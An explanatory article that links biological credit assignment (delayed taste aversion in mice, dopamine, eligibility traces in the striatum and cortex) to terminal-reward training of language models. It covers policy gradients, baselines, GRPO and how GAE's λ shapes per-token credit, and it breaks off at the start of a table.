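# Biological credit assignment and terminal rewards for long language-model outputs

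## The delayed-reward problem in animals and language models

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which earlier actions to reinforce or weaken in response to a later outcome. Neuroscientists face this problem when they study how animals learn from delayed consequences, as do engineers who use reinforcement learning, a family of training methods in which a system acts, receives a score, and changes so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely.

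In an experiment at Princeton, mice drank grape Kool-Aid, a flavour they had never tasted, and half an hour later an injection of lithium chloride made them ill. When offered the flavour and plain water two days later, they avoided the flavour. *A neural mechanism for learning from delayed postingestive feedback* (Zimmerman, Bolkan and colleagues, 2025), which reports the experiment, calls such learning a classic case of credit assignment. One pairing is enough, even when several hours separate the meal from the illness. In that time the animal has done and sensed many other things, and the nausea doesn't indicate which experience caused it.

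A coding agent faces a similar gap. The agent is a language model, a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, with access to tools such as a command line. It receives a bug report, then opens files, runs commands and edits code over dozens of turns. A turn is one response from the model and ends when the environment replies. A test suite runs on the patch only after the last turn, and the patch fails. The agent may have misread an error message in its third turn and worked competently from there on, but the failed test doesn't show where the mistake happened.

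In both cases, one late signal must be divided among many earlier events. A pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit of information, however long the attempt was. Zhang (2026) points out in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment, that for agents this means identifying both which turn mattered and which tokens within that turn did. The comparison between mouse and agent is an inference from their shared structure, and the two differ in ways that matter later.

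### Policy, reward and value

The two fields share much of their vocabulary, which Jensen (2023) explains for biologists in *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience*. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, written π(a | s). For a language model, the situation s is the text so far and the action a is the next token. After the line "average = total /", for instance, a policy might put probability 0.6 on "count", 0.3 on "len" and 0.1 on everything else. Training changes these probabilities by adjusting the network's weights. But for an agent, part of the situation is outside the text, in files the agent has not opened or web pages that may change. A trajectory is the full record of one attempt, including the tool outputs that the model read but did not write.

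A terminal reward is a single score given at the end of a trajectory. For example, a model that writes a patch might receive 1 if the patch passes its tests and 0 if it fails, with no reward at any earlier token. Many textbook problems give feedback more often. In Jensen's running example, a walker on a grid loses 1 point for each ordinary step, loses 100 for stepping off a cliff and gains 50 for reaching the goal, so every move gets some feedback.

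Value is the reward expected from a given point onward under the current policy. With pass-or-fail rewards, it is the chance of success. Suppose engineers stopped the coding agent after its tenth turn, copied the machine's whole state, and let the agent finish from there a hundred times. If thirty of the resulting patches passed, the value at that point would be about 0.3.

The value of a state depends on the policy followed from there. In Jensen's grid, squares beside the cliff have high value under the best policy but low value under a policy that moves at random, even when they are close to the goal, because random moves often lead to a fall. Likewise, a half-finished patch has a higher value if a stronger model will complete it, and its value changes as training changes the model. Running a hundred continuations from every token would take far too much compute, so some methods train a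 critic, a network that predicts value. Its output layer, the value head, produces one number per token position.

Jensen's general definition of value also includes a discount factor γ, which multiplies a reward k steps away by γ to the power k. Training on long outputs usually sets γ to 1, because at γ = 0.99 a reward 4,096 tokens away would shrink to about a billionth of a billionth of its size.

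### The policy-gradient update

The basic method for turning a reward into a change of weights is the policy gradient. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, write its simplest form for a trajectory τ of H tokens as

ĝ(τ) = r(τ) × Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ), with t running from 1 to H.

The term ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the direction to move the weights to make token aₜ more probable in context sₜ. The formula adds up these directions over the whole attempt and multiplies the sum by the reward. If the patch passed, every token in the attempt becomes a little more probable, and if it failed, the reward is 0 and the weights don't change.

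Suppose the model wrote the token "count", to which it had given probability 0.6. At the network's output, the update raises the score of "count" in proportion to 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 and lowers the score of "len", another possible token, in proportion to its probability, 0.3. The update multiplies both changes by the reward. If the model had given "count" a probability near 1, its score would hardly change.

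Useful tokens appear in successful attempts more often than their alternatives do, and this difference accumulates over many attempts, even though any one successful attempt may be full of useless steps. The estimator is unbiased, meaning its average over trajectories equals the true gradient of the expected reward, but it is noisy.

Much of that noise comes from predictable rewards. On an easy task that the model solves nine times in ten, another success provides little information, yet the formula reinforces all of its tokens at full strength. Subtracting a baseline, the expected reward, from the actual reward reduces this noise. With a baseline of 0.3, a pass counts as +0.7 and a failure as −0.3, so the model also learns from failed attempts.

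Subtracting a baseline does not shift the average update, and the reason is short. In any context the probabilities of all possible tokens sum to 1, and the gradient of a constant is zero. Therefore

Σₐ π(a | s) ∇ log π(a | s) = Σₐ ∇ π(a | s) = ∇ 1 = 0.

The average of ∇ log π over the tokens the model could pick is zero, and it stays zero if ∇ log π is multiplied by any number that does not depend on which token the model picked. A baseline that meets this condition leaves the average update correct even if it is badly wrong, though it then removes less noise.

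The advantage of a token is the number that says how strongly training reinforces or weakens it. In the ideal definition it is Q(s, a) − V(s), where V(s) is the value before the token and Q(s, a) is the expected reward once the model has written it. The same definition works for whole turns. If the agent's chance of success stands at 0.3 and rises to 0.5 when it opens the file that contains the bug, that turn has an advantage of +0.2. Reading an irrelevant file, if it costs nothing, has an advantage of 0. The update then becomes

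ĝ = Σₜ Aₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ),

or in words: reinforce each token in proportion to its advantage. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), for years the standard algorithm for language models, adds a limit on how far one update can profit from changing a token's probability.

Q and V are not directly observable, so Aₜ is always an estimate. PPO estimates it from a critic's predictions along the trajectory, using generalized advantage estimation (GAE). The main alternative does not use a critic.

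### Group baselines

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples several attempts at the same prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline. It spread quickly after the Chinese company DeepSeek used it to train its reasoning model R1, and Wei and colleagues report that open-source developers have since largely abandoned critics, for reasons of memory, simplicity and distrust of the value estimates. For attempt i in a group of G attempts, with reward rᵢ, group mean r̄ and group standard deviation σ, the advantage is

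Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ.

A variant, Dr. GRPO, leaves out the division and uses rᵢ − r̄. In the leave-one-out form, the baseline for attempt i is the average of the other G − 1 rewards. This meets the condition above exactly, because an attempt's own tokens cannot influence its own baseline. The difference from Dr. GRPO is smaller than it sounds: a line of algebra shows that rᵢ − r̄ equals the leave-one-out advantage times (G − 1)/G, so the two differ only by a constant factor when the group size is fixed. With eight attempts of which two pass, the numbers are these:

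| Rule | Each passing attempt | Each failing attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Dr. GRPO: rᵢ − r̄ | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| GRPO: (rᵢ − r̄) / σ | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| Leave-one-out | +0.86 | −0.29 |

Dividing by σ changes how much different prompts count. Under GRPO, a single success in eight attempts gets an advantage of 2.65, while each success in a group where half pass gets 1. Without the division, the advantages are 0.875 and 0.5. If all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the prompt provides no reward signal in that round.

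The formula indexes the advantage only by attempt, so every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, from the first line of reasoning to the last edit. In Zhang's illustration, one wrong tool call at turn 3 receives the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it. Similarly, if a lucky final fix makes an attempt succeed, training reinforces all the blunders that came before it.

A model can still learn the right lesson from uniform credit, but it needs more attempts. A harmless command is penalized undeservedly in a failed attempt, but it also appears in successful ones, and over enough attempts the rewards and penalties cancel out. The extra attempts are often acceptable for short answers, and GRPO has trained strong reasoning models. They are harder to justify when each attempt is a long session with a computer.

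### Synapses, dopamine and the striatum

The mouse learns from drinking once and falling ill once, with no group of parallel attempts to average over.

Learning changes an animal's brain mainly by altering the strength of synapses, the junctions through which one neuron passes signals to another. The stronger the synapse, the more the sending neuron's activity affects the receiving one, so a synapse is the nearest biological counterpart of a weight in an artificial network. Dopamine neurons, most of which are in the midbrain, release dopamine from widely branching fibres, and a single burst can reach a great many synapses at once. Their firing appears to track the difference between the reward an animal expected and the reward it got. Jensen describes the theory that this difference drives learning as well established, but notes that recent experiments have challenged its simple form. One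 of the main targets of dopamine neurons is the striatum, a large structure deep in the forebrain that also receives input from the cortex and helps to select actions. These connections and its role in choosing actions make it a natural place to study how a late reward changes an earlier choice.

A dopamine burst, like a GRPO advantage calculated from the group baseline, sends roughly one signal to many candidates for credit at once, though this comparison is an inference and not Jensen's claim. But a training computer keeps the complete transcript of each attempt, so it can later work out how each weight contributed to every token. A synapse has no such record, so either some trace of the earlier activity has to persist until the outcome arrives, or the activity itself has to recur.

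### How long agent runs are now

The length of tasks an agent can complete is usually measured by its time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a running record kept by the independent evaluator METR, defines the 50% horizon as the task length, measured by the time a human expert needs, at which an agent succeeds half the time. OpenAI's GPT-5, which METR added in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in METR's 20 November 2026 report *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, describe public models' abilities relevant to AI research and development as improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

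These are hours of human work, not machine time. According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions. The figures also exclude long lists of short, separate jobs. METR's example of a multi-hour task is debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. Credit assignment is difficult in such a task because the value of an early step may depend on what happens much later.

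Tokens and turns are the units that matter for training. Zhang reports that single answers range from about 500 tokens on school mathematics to more than 30,000 on hard competition problems. Agent runs take 10 to over 100 turns and routinely reach 100,000 to 500,000 tokens. In one set-up for SWE-bench, a test built from real software issues, runs averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens.

Experiments that train models have tighter limits than those that test them. Wei and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on command-line tasks with at most 65,536 tokens of context and 64 turns. Their mathematics runs allowed 4,096 tokens and a single turn. Even within this one paper, the token limits differ by a factor of sixteen, and both are far below the upper end of Zhang's range.

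Wei and colleagues also show how length can affect the variance of the simple estimator, which multiplies the summed gradient terms of a whole trajectory by its reward. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the squared size of each token's gradient term averages at most some constant C. In the square of the sum, the cross terms between different tokens average to zero, for the same reason that a baseline adds no bias. This leaves one term of at most C for each of the H tokens, so the variance of the estimate is at most C × H. Going from 4,096 tokens to 65,536 raises this bound sixteenfold, and keeping the noise at the same level could take a batch sixteen times as large, provided the true gradient does not change in size. Because this is an upper bound, the variance in real training may be lower. In the simulated control tasks where Wei and colleagues measured the noise relative to the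 gradient, it rose with the length of the episode.

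## How GAE turns one final reward into a signal for every token

A critic can reduce this noise without a group of parallel attempts, because at every token of a single attempt it estimates the chance that the attempt will succeed. GAE combines those estimates with the final reward to produce one advantage per token.

Suppose a model writes a correct 1,000-token answer to a math problem and receives a reward of 1. The chance of success is 0.3 until token 400, which begins a substitution that makes the problem much easier and raises the chance to 0.8. The chance stays at 0.8 until token 1,000, which completes the final answer and determines the outcome.

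### The critic's predictions

The computation begins once the attempt is over. According to NVIDIA's *An In-Depth Walkthrough of PPO in NeMo RL*, a guide to a software library for this kind of training, the model generates responses, the environment scores them, and the critic predicts values before the program computes advantages and then changes any weights. In this library, the critic is a second language model with the same architecture as the policy, except that a value head replaces the layer that scores every token in the vocabulary.

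The critic processes the whole transcript in one pass, but its prediction at each position can use only the text up to that point. Let sₜ be the prompt plus all tokens before token t, V(sₜ) the true value of sₜ, and V̂(sₜ) the critic's prediction. In the example, an accurate critic outputs 0.3 for s₁ through s₄₀₀ and 0.8 for s₄₀₁ through s₁₀₀₀.

### TD errors

The temporal-difference (TD) error at token t compares two neighbouring predictions:

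δₜ = rₜ + γV̂(sₜ₊₁) − V̂(sₜ).

Here rₜ is the reward that arrives after token t. It is 0 except at the last token, T, where it equals the final reward R. Nothing follows the last token, so the prediction after it is set to 0. With γ at its usual value of 1, the TD error at each token before the last is the change in the critic's prediction when the model adds that token, and at the last token it is the final reward minus the critic's last prediction.

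With the accurate critic, the only nonzero TD errors are 0.5 at token 400 and 0.2 at token 1,000. They add up to 0.7, the difference between the final reward of 1 and the first prediction of 0.3. When γ is 1, the TD errors of an attempt always add up to R − V̂(s₁). The critic's later predictions affect only how this total is divided among the tokens.

TD errors can therefore be understood as a reshaped reward, as Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) explain in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*. If the value function is exact, an action's whole average effect on later reward appears in its own TD error. The benefit of the substitution in the example comes 600 tokens later, but an accurate critic's prediction rises as soon as the substitution appears in the text.

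For ordinary text, the TD error of an exact value function equals the advantage. As Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, adding a chosen token to a text has only one possible result, so Q(sₜ, aₜ) is rₜ + V(sₜ₊₁) when γ is 1. If an unpredictable tool reply follows the token, the TD error equals the advantage only on average over the possible replies.

### Summing the errors backward

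With an exact critic, the TD errors would be enough. Real critics make mistakes, and they may respond to a good step only some time after it. GAE therefore gives each token a share of the TD errors that follow it:

Âₜ = Σₗ (γλ)ˡ δₜ₊ₗ, with l running from 0 to T − t.

The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the shares shrink with distance, much as an eligibility trace fades with time. A program doesn't need to compute a separate sum for each token. It starts at the end of the attempt and works backward with

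Âₜ = δₜ + γλÂₜ₊₁.

At λ = 0, each token receives only its own TD error. In the example, token 400 gets 0.5, token 1,000 gets 0.2 and the other 998 tokens get 0.

At λ = 1, again with γ = 1, the sum telescopes:

Âₜ = (V̂(sₜ₊₁) − V̂(sₜ)) + (V̂(sₜ₊₂) − V̂(sₜ₊₁)) + … + (R − V̂(s_T)) = R − V̂(sₜ).

Every prediction after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel, leaving the final reward minus the current prediction. Tokens 1 to 400 each get 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, and tokens 401 to 1,000 each get 1 − 0.8 = 0.2.

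At λ = 0.95, token t before the jump gets about 0.5 × 0.95⁴⁰⁰⁻ᵗ. Token 400 gets 0.5, and token 386, 14 places earlier, gets 0.5 × 0.95¹⁴, or about 0.24. Token 300 gets about 0.003.

Token 386 gets a credit of 0.24 even though it didn't change the chance of success, which was 0.3 both before and after it. But other attempts cancel this credit. Suppose the model finds the substitution in a quarter of its attempts. For the value before token 400 to be 0.3, the value after the model's other choices there must average about 0.13, a fall of 0.17. Token 386 then gets +0.24 in a quarter of the attempts and about −0.08 in the rest, which averages to zero. With an accurate critic, raising λ above 0 adds this kind of noise and has no benefit.

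A λ above 0 helps when the critic's prediction rises late. Suppose it rises only at token 414, once the model has written out the result of the substitution. At λ = 0, token 414 gets the credit of 0.5 and token 400 gets none. At λ = 0.95, token 400 still gets 0.24. The credit halves about every 13.5 tokens going back, so this setting can make up for a delay of a dozen tokens but not one of several hundred.

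GAE can also be written as a weighted average of k-step advantage estimates, as Wei and colleagues do. With γ = 1 and a single final reward, the k-step estimate is V̂(sₜ₊ₖ) − V̂(sₜ), the change in the critic's prediction over the next k tokens. Using a later prediction in place of the final reward is called bootstrapping. The Monte Carlo estimate, R − V̂(sₜ), runs to the end of the attempt and uses the reward actually observed. GAE gives each k-step estimate a weight of (1 − λ)λᵏ⁻¹ and leaves the remaining weight, λᵀ⁻ᵗ, for the Monte Carlo estimate. At token 400 with λ = 0.95, that weight is 0.95⁶⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴, so nearly all of the token's advantage comes from the critic's predictions.

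### Fitting the critic to its targets

The same attempt also provides training data for the critic. Its target at each position is the λ-return, which is the old prediction plus the advantage:

Gₜ = V̂(sₜ) + Âₜ.

With a single final reward, Gₜ is a weighted average of the critic's later predictions and that reward, using the weights just given. Training then adjusts the critic to reduce the squared difference between V̂(sₜ) and Gₜ, holding Gₜ fixed.

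At λ = 0, the target is the next prediction. With the accurate critic, the target at token 400 is 0.8. At λ = 0.95, the target at token 386 is 0.3 + 0.24 = 0.54. At λ = 1, the target at every position is the final reward, which engineers call a Monte Carlo target.

Squared error over many attempts is smallest when the prediction equals the average of the targets. A successful attempt gives token 386 a target of 1 even though its true value is 0.3, but if 30% of attempts that reach a similar point succeed, the ones and zeros average 0.3. Monte Carlo targets are noisy but correct on average, while a bootstrapped target also includes any errors in later predictions.

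The order of the updates matters too. Schulman and colleagues warn against refitting the critic and then computing the policy's advantages from the refitted version. In the extreme case, the critic fits the latest attempts so closely that every TD error becomes zero, and the policy learns nothing. NVIDIA's library updates the critic before the policy, but avoids this problem by computing the advantages before changing either network.

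### A bad baseline adds noise but no bias

At λ = 1, the policy update uses the critic only for V̂(sₜ), which the formula subtracts from the reward. By the earlier argument about baselines, a bad critic therefore does not bias the update. The full proof treats the baseline and the reward separately, following the appendix to Schulman and colleagues' paper.

Let b be a baseline for token t that is statistically independent of the choice of that token once the preceding text is given. Hold the text sₜ fixed and average over the tokens the model could write next:

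E[b ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) | sₜ] = E[b | sₜ] × Σₐ π(a | sₜ) ∇ log π(a | sₜ) = E[b | sₜ] × 0 = 0.

The first step splits the average of a product into a product of averages, which is valid because the factors are independent. The sum is the average of ∇ log π over the possible tokens, which the earlier argument showed to be zero. The result is therefore zero for every text sₜ, and so is its average over all texts. The same argument works for every position t.

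For the reward, hold both sₜ and the chosen token aₜ fixed and average over everything that could follow. The average of R is then Q(sₜ, aₜ), by the definition of Q. Putting the two parts together gives

E[(R − b) ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)] = E[Q(sₜ, aₜ) ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)] = E[(Q(sₜ, aₜ) − V(sₜ)) ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)].

The last step is allowed because V(sₜ) is itself a valid baseline, so subtracting it changes nothing on average. Any valid b therefore leads to the same expected update as the ideal advantage. ∎

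The critic's prediction V̂(sₜ) meets the condition because it uses only the text before token t. Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026) point out in *Le Critique* that the condition also allows the critic to use extra information, such as a reference solution or other attempts at the same problem with their rewards, because neither depends on the token the model is about to write. The condition rules out later tokens from the same attempt, the attempt's own reward, and feedback that arrives afterwards. It is sufficient for an unbiased update but not necessary.

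If a critic stuck at 0.3 for the whole answer replaced the accurate one in the example, all 1,000 tokens would get 0.7 at λ = 1, including the 600 written after the substitution. Token 400 would still get the right credit on average, because 80% of the attempts that contain the substitution succeed and give it +0.7, while the other 20% fail and give it −0.3. The average is 0.56 − 0.06 = 0.5, which is its true advantage.

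The tokens after the substitution also get an average advantage of +0.5, although they did not raise the expected reward. In this example, however, any token the model could write there would get the same average credit, so the updates toward different tokens cancel out on average. The stuck critic does make the updates noisier. Across attempts that contain the substitution, the average squared advantage at these later positions is 0.41 with the stuck critic and 0.16 with the accurate one. Training with the stuck critic therefore needs more attempts to average out the noise, but the average update still points in the right direction.

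### A wrong critic biases the update when λ is below 1

Below λ = 1, predictions made after token t also enter its advantage. The proof does not cover them, because token t is part of the text from which the critic makes them. To see the effect, write the critic's prediction as the true value plus an error, V̂(s) = V(s) + e(s). Putting this into the weighted average shows how much the errors change the advantage:

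−e(sₜ) + (1 − λ) Σₖ λᵏ⁻¹ e(sₜ₊ₖ), with k running from 1 to T − t.

The first term is an error in the baseline and disappears on average, but the sum generally does not. If the critic tends to overestimate the value of texts that follow one token and underestimate the value of those that follow another, training will favour the first token even when both lead to success equally often. If all answers have the same length, a constant error across positions does no harm, because it changes the advantages of all possible tokens equally. If the critic is exact, the sum is zero and the update is unbiased at any λ.

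The stuck critic's predictions are correct before the substitution and 0.5 too low after it. This error is harmful because it misses the entire difference that token 400 made. Because the predictions never change, the only nonzero TD error is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, at the last token. At λ = 0.95, token t receives an advantage of 0.7 × 0.95¹⁰⁰⁰⁻ᵗ, which is about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ for token 386.

The table shows the advantages in this one successful attempt. Entries marked "≈ 0" are positive but smaller than a billionth.

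| Token | Accurate, λ = 1 | Accurate, λ = 0.95 | Accurate, λ = 0 | Stuck, λ = 1 | Stuck, λ = 0.95 | Stuck, λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | ≈ 0 | 0 | 0.7 | ≈ 0 | 0 |
| 386 | 0.7 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.7 | ≈ 0 | 0 |
| 400 (substitution) | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | ≈ 0 | 0 |
| 401 | 0.2 | ≈ 0 | 0 | 0.7 | ≈ 0 | 0 |
| 986 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.34 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

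With the critic stuck and λ = 0.95, almost all the credit goes to the last few dozen tokens, and more data would not change this. Averaged over any number of attempts, the substitution's advantage is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, when it should be 0.5. Wei and colleagues note more generally that larger batches reduce noise but cannot correct an average gradient that points the wrong way. Schulman and colleagues consider bias more dangerous than noise because it may make training settle on a poor policy even with unlimited samples.

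A small λ loses a distant reward only when the critic fails to predict it. Descriptions of GAE often warn that a λ of 0.95 makes such a reward vanish, which is correct for the weight on the last TD error, since it shrinks as λᵀ⁻ᵗ. The substitution at token 400 was 600 tokens from the reward under both critics, but with the accurate critic it received its full 0.5 even at λ = 0. That critic had learned from earlier attempts that such a substitution usually leads to success, so its value estimate rose at that token and the credit did not have to come from the last TD error.

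### Targets that confirm the critic's own errors

Bootstrapped targets can also keep a critic from learning that information. With λ = 0.95, the stuck critic's target at token 400 is 0.3 plus about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴, so training barely changes its prediction there. Averaged over the whole answer, the critic's squared error is 0.005 against its own targets but 0.49 against the actual reward. Only the last few dozen positions have targets far from 0.3. Predictions at earlier positions can't improve much until the later ones have, which may take many rounds of training.

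Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026) found a similar illusion in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, where they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems it could already solve. They tracked explained variance, the fraction of the variation in the targets that the critic's predictions account for. With targets bootstrapped at λ = 0.99, explained variance quickly approached its maximum of 1, even though policy training remained unstable. These targets contained the critic's old predictions, so the updated critic could match them without predicting the real outcome well. With Monte Carlo targets, rewards improved faster and more steadily, and explained variance fell to a more believable level.

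In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) proposed using different values of λ for the policy and the critic, for instance 0.95 for the policy's advantages and 1 for the critic's targets. The critic then learns from real outcomes, while the policy still benefits from reduced noise. They also conclude from a derivation that an arbitrary value function adds no further bias to the policy gradient. But the algebra removes only the baseline term, −V̂(sₜ). The bootstrapped predictions remain, and errors in them can still bias the update whenever the policy's λ is below 1. Training the critic on Monte Carlo targets (λ = 1) can reduce these errors but isn't guaranteed to eliminate them.

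### How λ = 0.95 became the default

The usual choice of λ comes from experiments with simulated robots. Schulman and colleagues trace the formula to a 1998 paper by Kimura and Kobayashi, but they analysed it more generally and showed that it could train large neural networks for difficult control tasks. Their two-legged robot learned to run best with λ between 0.96 and 0.99. The one-step estimate alone (λ = 0) was too biased and gave poor results.

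Those robots received a reward every hundredth of a second, mostly for moving forward. Even a sum over only the next few dozen steps included real rewards, so some of them still affected the result when the critic was inaccurate. This may also be why Schulman and colleagues saw no difference between Monte Carlo and bootstrapped targets for the critic. In a language-model answer with one final score, a few dozen steps usually contain no reward.

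Yuan and colleagues trace the default λ of 0.95 to robot simulations and Atari games, where rewards accumulate over an episode and their total is very noisy. A single pass-or-fail score does not accumulate, which weakens the case for such strong smoothing. But NVIDIA's guide still lists λ = 0.95 with γ = 1, and optional separate settings for the policy and critic.

Small differences in λ matter a great deal over long answers. This table gives λⁿ, the fraction of a TD error that reaches a token n places earlier:

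| Distance in tokens | λ = 0.95 | λ = 0.99 | λ = 0.999888 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.998 |
| 100 | 0.006 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| 600 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.002 | 0.94 |
| 8,192 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁸³ | 2 × 10⁻³⁶ | 0.40 |

Venkatraman and colleagues chose the value in the last column so that the first token of an 8,192-token answer would receive about 40% of the final signal. On a mixture of automatically generated reasoning problems, this value gave clearly higher rewards than λ = 1, both with an ordinary critic and with one that could see the correct answer. The comparison used only two training runs per setting, so the size of the gain is uncertain. The result still suggests that a little bootstrapping can help despite the bias it adds, and that experiments comparing only λ = 0.95 with λ = 1 may miss the useful range.

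Recent training of large agents also keeps λ close to 1. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a method used to train GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters. In the paper's experiments, the critic learns from Monte Carlo targets, while the policy uses a λ slightly below 1 that rises with the length of the attempt.

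## Synaptic eligibility traces and the λ of GAE

A synapse can hold a temporary chemical mark, called an eligibility trace, but not a full record of what happened before a reward. *Eligibility Traces and Plasticity on Behavioral Time Scales* (Gerstner, Lehmann and colleagues, 2018) dates the idea to the 1960s or earlier, but most of the direct evidence for traces that last seconds is from 2014 or later.

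### The three-factor rule

In the standard theory, a synapse changes only if the sending and receiving neurons are both active and a signal such as dopamine arrives later. Frémaux and Gerstner (2016), in *Neuromodulated Spike-Timing-Dependent Plasticity, and Theory of Three-Factor Learning Rules*, illustrate this with an animal in a T-shaped maze. At the junction, cells in the hippocampus that represent this location are active. If the animal turns left, cells in the striatum that represent "turn left" are active too. This joint activity marks the synapses from the location cells to the "turn left" cells. The synapses from the location cells to the "turn right" cells stay unmarked because the "turn right" cells are inactive.

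The animal then walks down the left arm and finds food. Dopamine reaches both sets of synapses but strengthens only the marked ones. On the next visit, the location cells drive the "turn left" cells more strongly.

Gerstner and colleagues write the rule as two equations. Let x be the activity of the sending neuron, y the state of the receiving neuron, e the trace, w the strength of the synapse, and M the third factor, for instance dopamine relative to its usual level. Then

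de/dt = η f(x) g(y) − e/τ

dw/dt = e × M(t).

In the first equation, the functions f and g convert the two activities into numbers. Their product is large only when both neurons are active, and η sets how much each coincidence adds to the trace. The term −e/τ makes the trace fade to 37% of its starting size after τ seconds without further joint activity.

In the second equation, a synapse's strength changes only while its trace e and the third factor M are both present. If M is negative, as it may be when an expected reward fails to arrive, the marked synapses get weaker. M is the same for every synapse, so e alone determines which synapses change.

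One simulation in *Dopamine modulation of spike-timing-dependent plasticity for spatio-temporal spike pattern detection* sets τ to 1 second and the time constant of dopamine decay to 0.2 seconds. A dopamine burst 1 second after the joint activity then produces 37% of the change that an immediate burst would, falling to 14% after 2 seconds and about 2% after 4 seconds.

A trace can also last too long. Gerstner and colleagues imagine a baby who reaches for a bottle of milk three times, each attempt taking about a second, and succeeds on the third. If τ is 1 second and the milk arrives right after the third attempt, the traces of the three attempts are roughly 0.14, 0.37 and 1. If τ is 10 seconds, they are 0.82, 0.90 and 1, so the two failed movements get nearly as much credit as the successful one. Theorists therefore expected traces for simple actions to last about 0.2 to 2 seconds, well before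 anyone had measured them in the striatum.

### The window in the striatum

*A critical time window for dopamine actions on the structural plasticity of dendritic spines* (Yagishita et al., 2014) measured the time window for dopamine's action at single spines, the tiny bumps on a neuron where many of its synapses are. The neurons were from the nucleus accumbens, a part of the striatum that receives dense dopamine input.

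The researchers used a flash of light to release the transmitter glutamate at one spine, imitating a signal from another neuron, and then made the receiving neuron fire three times. They repeated this pairing ten times in one second. At a chosen delay, they used light to activate nearby dopamine fibres for 0.3 seconds. After 15 rounds, they measured the volume of the spine, which grows as the synapse gets stronger.

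Pairing without dopamine changed nothing. With dopamine, the spine grew only if the burst began between about 0.3 and 2 seconds after the start of the pairing, and it grew most at 0.6 seconds. Dopamine that began 1 second before the pairing, or 5 seconds after its start, had no effect. (Gerstner and colleagues count delays from the end of the one-second pairing, so the same results appear in their review with numbers one second smaller.)

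The lower limit of 0.3 seconds doesn't fit a simple fading trace, which would be strongest right after the activity. *Signaling models for dopamine-dependent temporal contiguity in striatal synaptic plasticity* (Urakubo, Yagishita and colleagues, 2020) explains the limit with a model of the chemistry inside the spine. Calcium that enters during the pairing prepares an enzyme, and dopamine then activates it. The preparation takes about 0.3 seconds to begin, so a dopamine burst that starts with the pairing ends too soon. The prepared state then fades with a time constant of about 2 seconds.

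Urakubo and colleagues chose both numbers to reproduce the observed window. Earlier measurements of this enzyme in insect-cell membranes gave 2.5 and 13 seconds, which is much too slow to produce that window. The model therefore shows that this mechanism could produce the window, but the enzyme's timing in striatal neurons still needs to be measured.

The window itself has better support. *A silent eligibility trace enables dopamine-dependent synaptic plasticity for reinforcement learning* (Shindou, Shindou and colleagues) reports a similar window of about 2 seconds in a different part of the striatum. The window also shows up in behaviour. In *A behavioural correlate of the synaptic eligibility trace in the nucleus accumbens* (Yamaguchi, Maeda and colleagues, 2022), mice heard a half-second tone and received sweetened water at various delays, 180 times in about an hour. They learned to lick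 at the tone if the water came within 1 second of the tone's start, but not if it came 2 seconds after it.

This learning failed when the researchers blocked an enzyme needed for synaptic change in the nucleus accumbens, but not when they blocked it in the prefrontal cortex. The limit stayed the same when they replaced the tone with direct stimulation of the nerve fibres that enter the nucleus accumbens, so it is unlikely to come from earlier in the hearing pathway.

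### Longer windows in cortex and hippocampus

Other brain regions have different windows and use different signals. In *Distinct Eligibility Traces for LTP and LTD in Cortical Synapses*, He, Huertas and colleagues (2015) found two kinds of trace in slices of visual and prefrontal cortex, depending on which neuron fired first. If the sending neuron fired just before the receiving one, a later dose of noradrenaline strengthened the synapse. If the order was reversed, a later dose of serotonin weakened it. Neither substance had a lasting effect when it came before the neurons fired. Dopamine could also strengthen synapses in prefrontal cortex, but not in visual cortex.

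The trace for strengthening a connection lasts longer than the trace for weakening it. In a simulated network, He and colleagues showed that competition between these traces can keep learning stable, so that connections stop growing once the network predicts when the reward will arrive.

*Retroactive modulation of spike timing-dependent plasticity by dopamine*, by Brzosko, Schultz and Paulsen, used a spike pairing that normally weakens hippocampal synapses. Gerstner and colleagues report that dopamine applied up to about a minute later turned the weakening into strengthening. But the dopamine was present for about ten minutes, and the synapse needed continued weak stimulation throughout. Gerstner and colleagues suspect that this process helps stabilize memories and isn't part of reward learning.

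In another hippocampal experiment, Bittner and colleagues used a plateau potential, a long electrical burst inside the receiving neuron, instead of a chemical signal. Inputs that were active a second or two before or after the plateau became much stronger after only five pairings. Since the plateau can come before the input, it can't be a reward signal in the usual sense. *The grand challenge in cellular neurophysiology*, an overview from September 2026, lists as an open question whether the same process operates outside this part of the hippocampus.

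| Synapses | Later signal | Delays tested |
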